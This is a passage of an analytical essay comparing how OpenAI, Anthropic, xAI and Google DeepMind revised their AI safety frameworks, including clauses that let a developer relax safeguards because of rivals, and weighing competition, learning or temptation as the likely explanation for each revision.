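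OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer produces a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger. Fortune reported that critics singled out this clause.

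The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is a sensible protection against a race to the bottom. If two companies adopted it, the one with weaker safeguards couldn't use the clause, so the other could never fall below that company's level. But if the rival had no safeguards at all, the requirement would allow very weak ones.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal safety group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't attach the clause's conditions to that judgement.

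Anthropic's 2026 policy reversed the default in METR's proposed escape clause. Under METR's proposal, a developer would pause unless it could show that its rivals gave it a reason to continue. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only if it has good evidence about where its rivals stand. It admits that it often won't have enough, and it would then be free to continue.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard is much better and would cost Anthropic no more, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by citing the danger from other companies' models, it must report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. METR had asked developers to exhaust such efforts before going ahead. Karnofsky describes the promises about rivals as signals of intent and thinks they have little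 upside or downside.

Writing a condition into a promise beforehand keeps a developer consistent, but it can make the promise unlikely to apply. Suppose a developer promises to pause only if all five of its rivals do, and each rival has an independent 70% chance of pausing. The promise then has a 17% chance of applying, because $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. If all six companies make the same promise, they can keep it either by all pausing or by all continuing, so they still need some way to start pausing together.

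The commitment binds the developer more if escaping it requires doing something unpleasant. METR's clause required the developer to say openly that it was running a catastrophic risk. Karnofsky says he would now tone down that language, because he expects a long period in which nobody can show whether the risk is high. The change would make the statement more accurate but also make the clause less unpleasant to use.

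Anthropic removed the promise before the situation described in its own warning about rivals had come about, and it never invoked that warning. Karnofsky considered keeping the promise until then, but thought that giving staff two incompatible plans for reducing risk would cause dysfunction. That is a reasonable point about management, but the early removal means that competition explains the change only as something Anthropic expected.

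### The best explanation for each revision

| Revision | Best explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Learning, from a year of running the policy | Convenience, because it relaxed some rules it had broken |
| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025) | Unclear: a conceptual reason, given 52 days before ASL-3 | Learning or temptation |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Competition for the clause about rivals; unclear for persuasion | Temptation or tidying up, for persuasion |
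| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Temptation: no new evidence, 8 days before ASL-3 | Learning what the rule required while trying to comply |
| xAI (August 2025) | Temptation: dropped draft thresholds after a model exceeded them | Almost anything, because it gave no reasons |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 and 3.1 (2025 and 2026) | Learning: loosened, then mostly tightened | Pressure on the first of the two |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Expected competition, with some learning about design | Temptation or insincerity |
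| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Learning: raised a threshold, then disclosed that it had met it | Low stakes, because crossing it no longer required a pause |

For Meta, Microsoft and Naver, too little is public about how close they were to their thresholds to choose an explanation.

Competition fits Anthropic's version 3.0 best, partly because of the legislation the company has supported since. A developer that gave up a promise only because its rivals hadn't made it should welcome a law that binds everyone, while one that simply wanted to continue should oppose it. Amodei has proposed such a law, which would let the government block training. This evidence is limited, because a developer risks little by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass.

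Internal records could settle some of the harder cases. For Anthropic's footnote, the most useful records would show when somebody first proposed the change and whether the security team had already concluded that the company would fail the old standard. If the proposal came before anyone knew the company would fail, temptation would be a much less plausible explanation.

Karnofsky mentions a private document, which he may publish in some form, about the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone. A dated copy would let outsiders compare the view he held beforehand with what the company does if those circumstances arise. Developers could similarly record, with each new framework, what evidence would justify loosening each commitment and how likely they think it is that rivals or governments will act. An outside body could hold the records until the next revision so that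 nobody could rewrite them.
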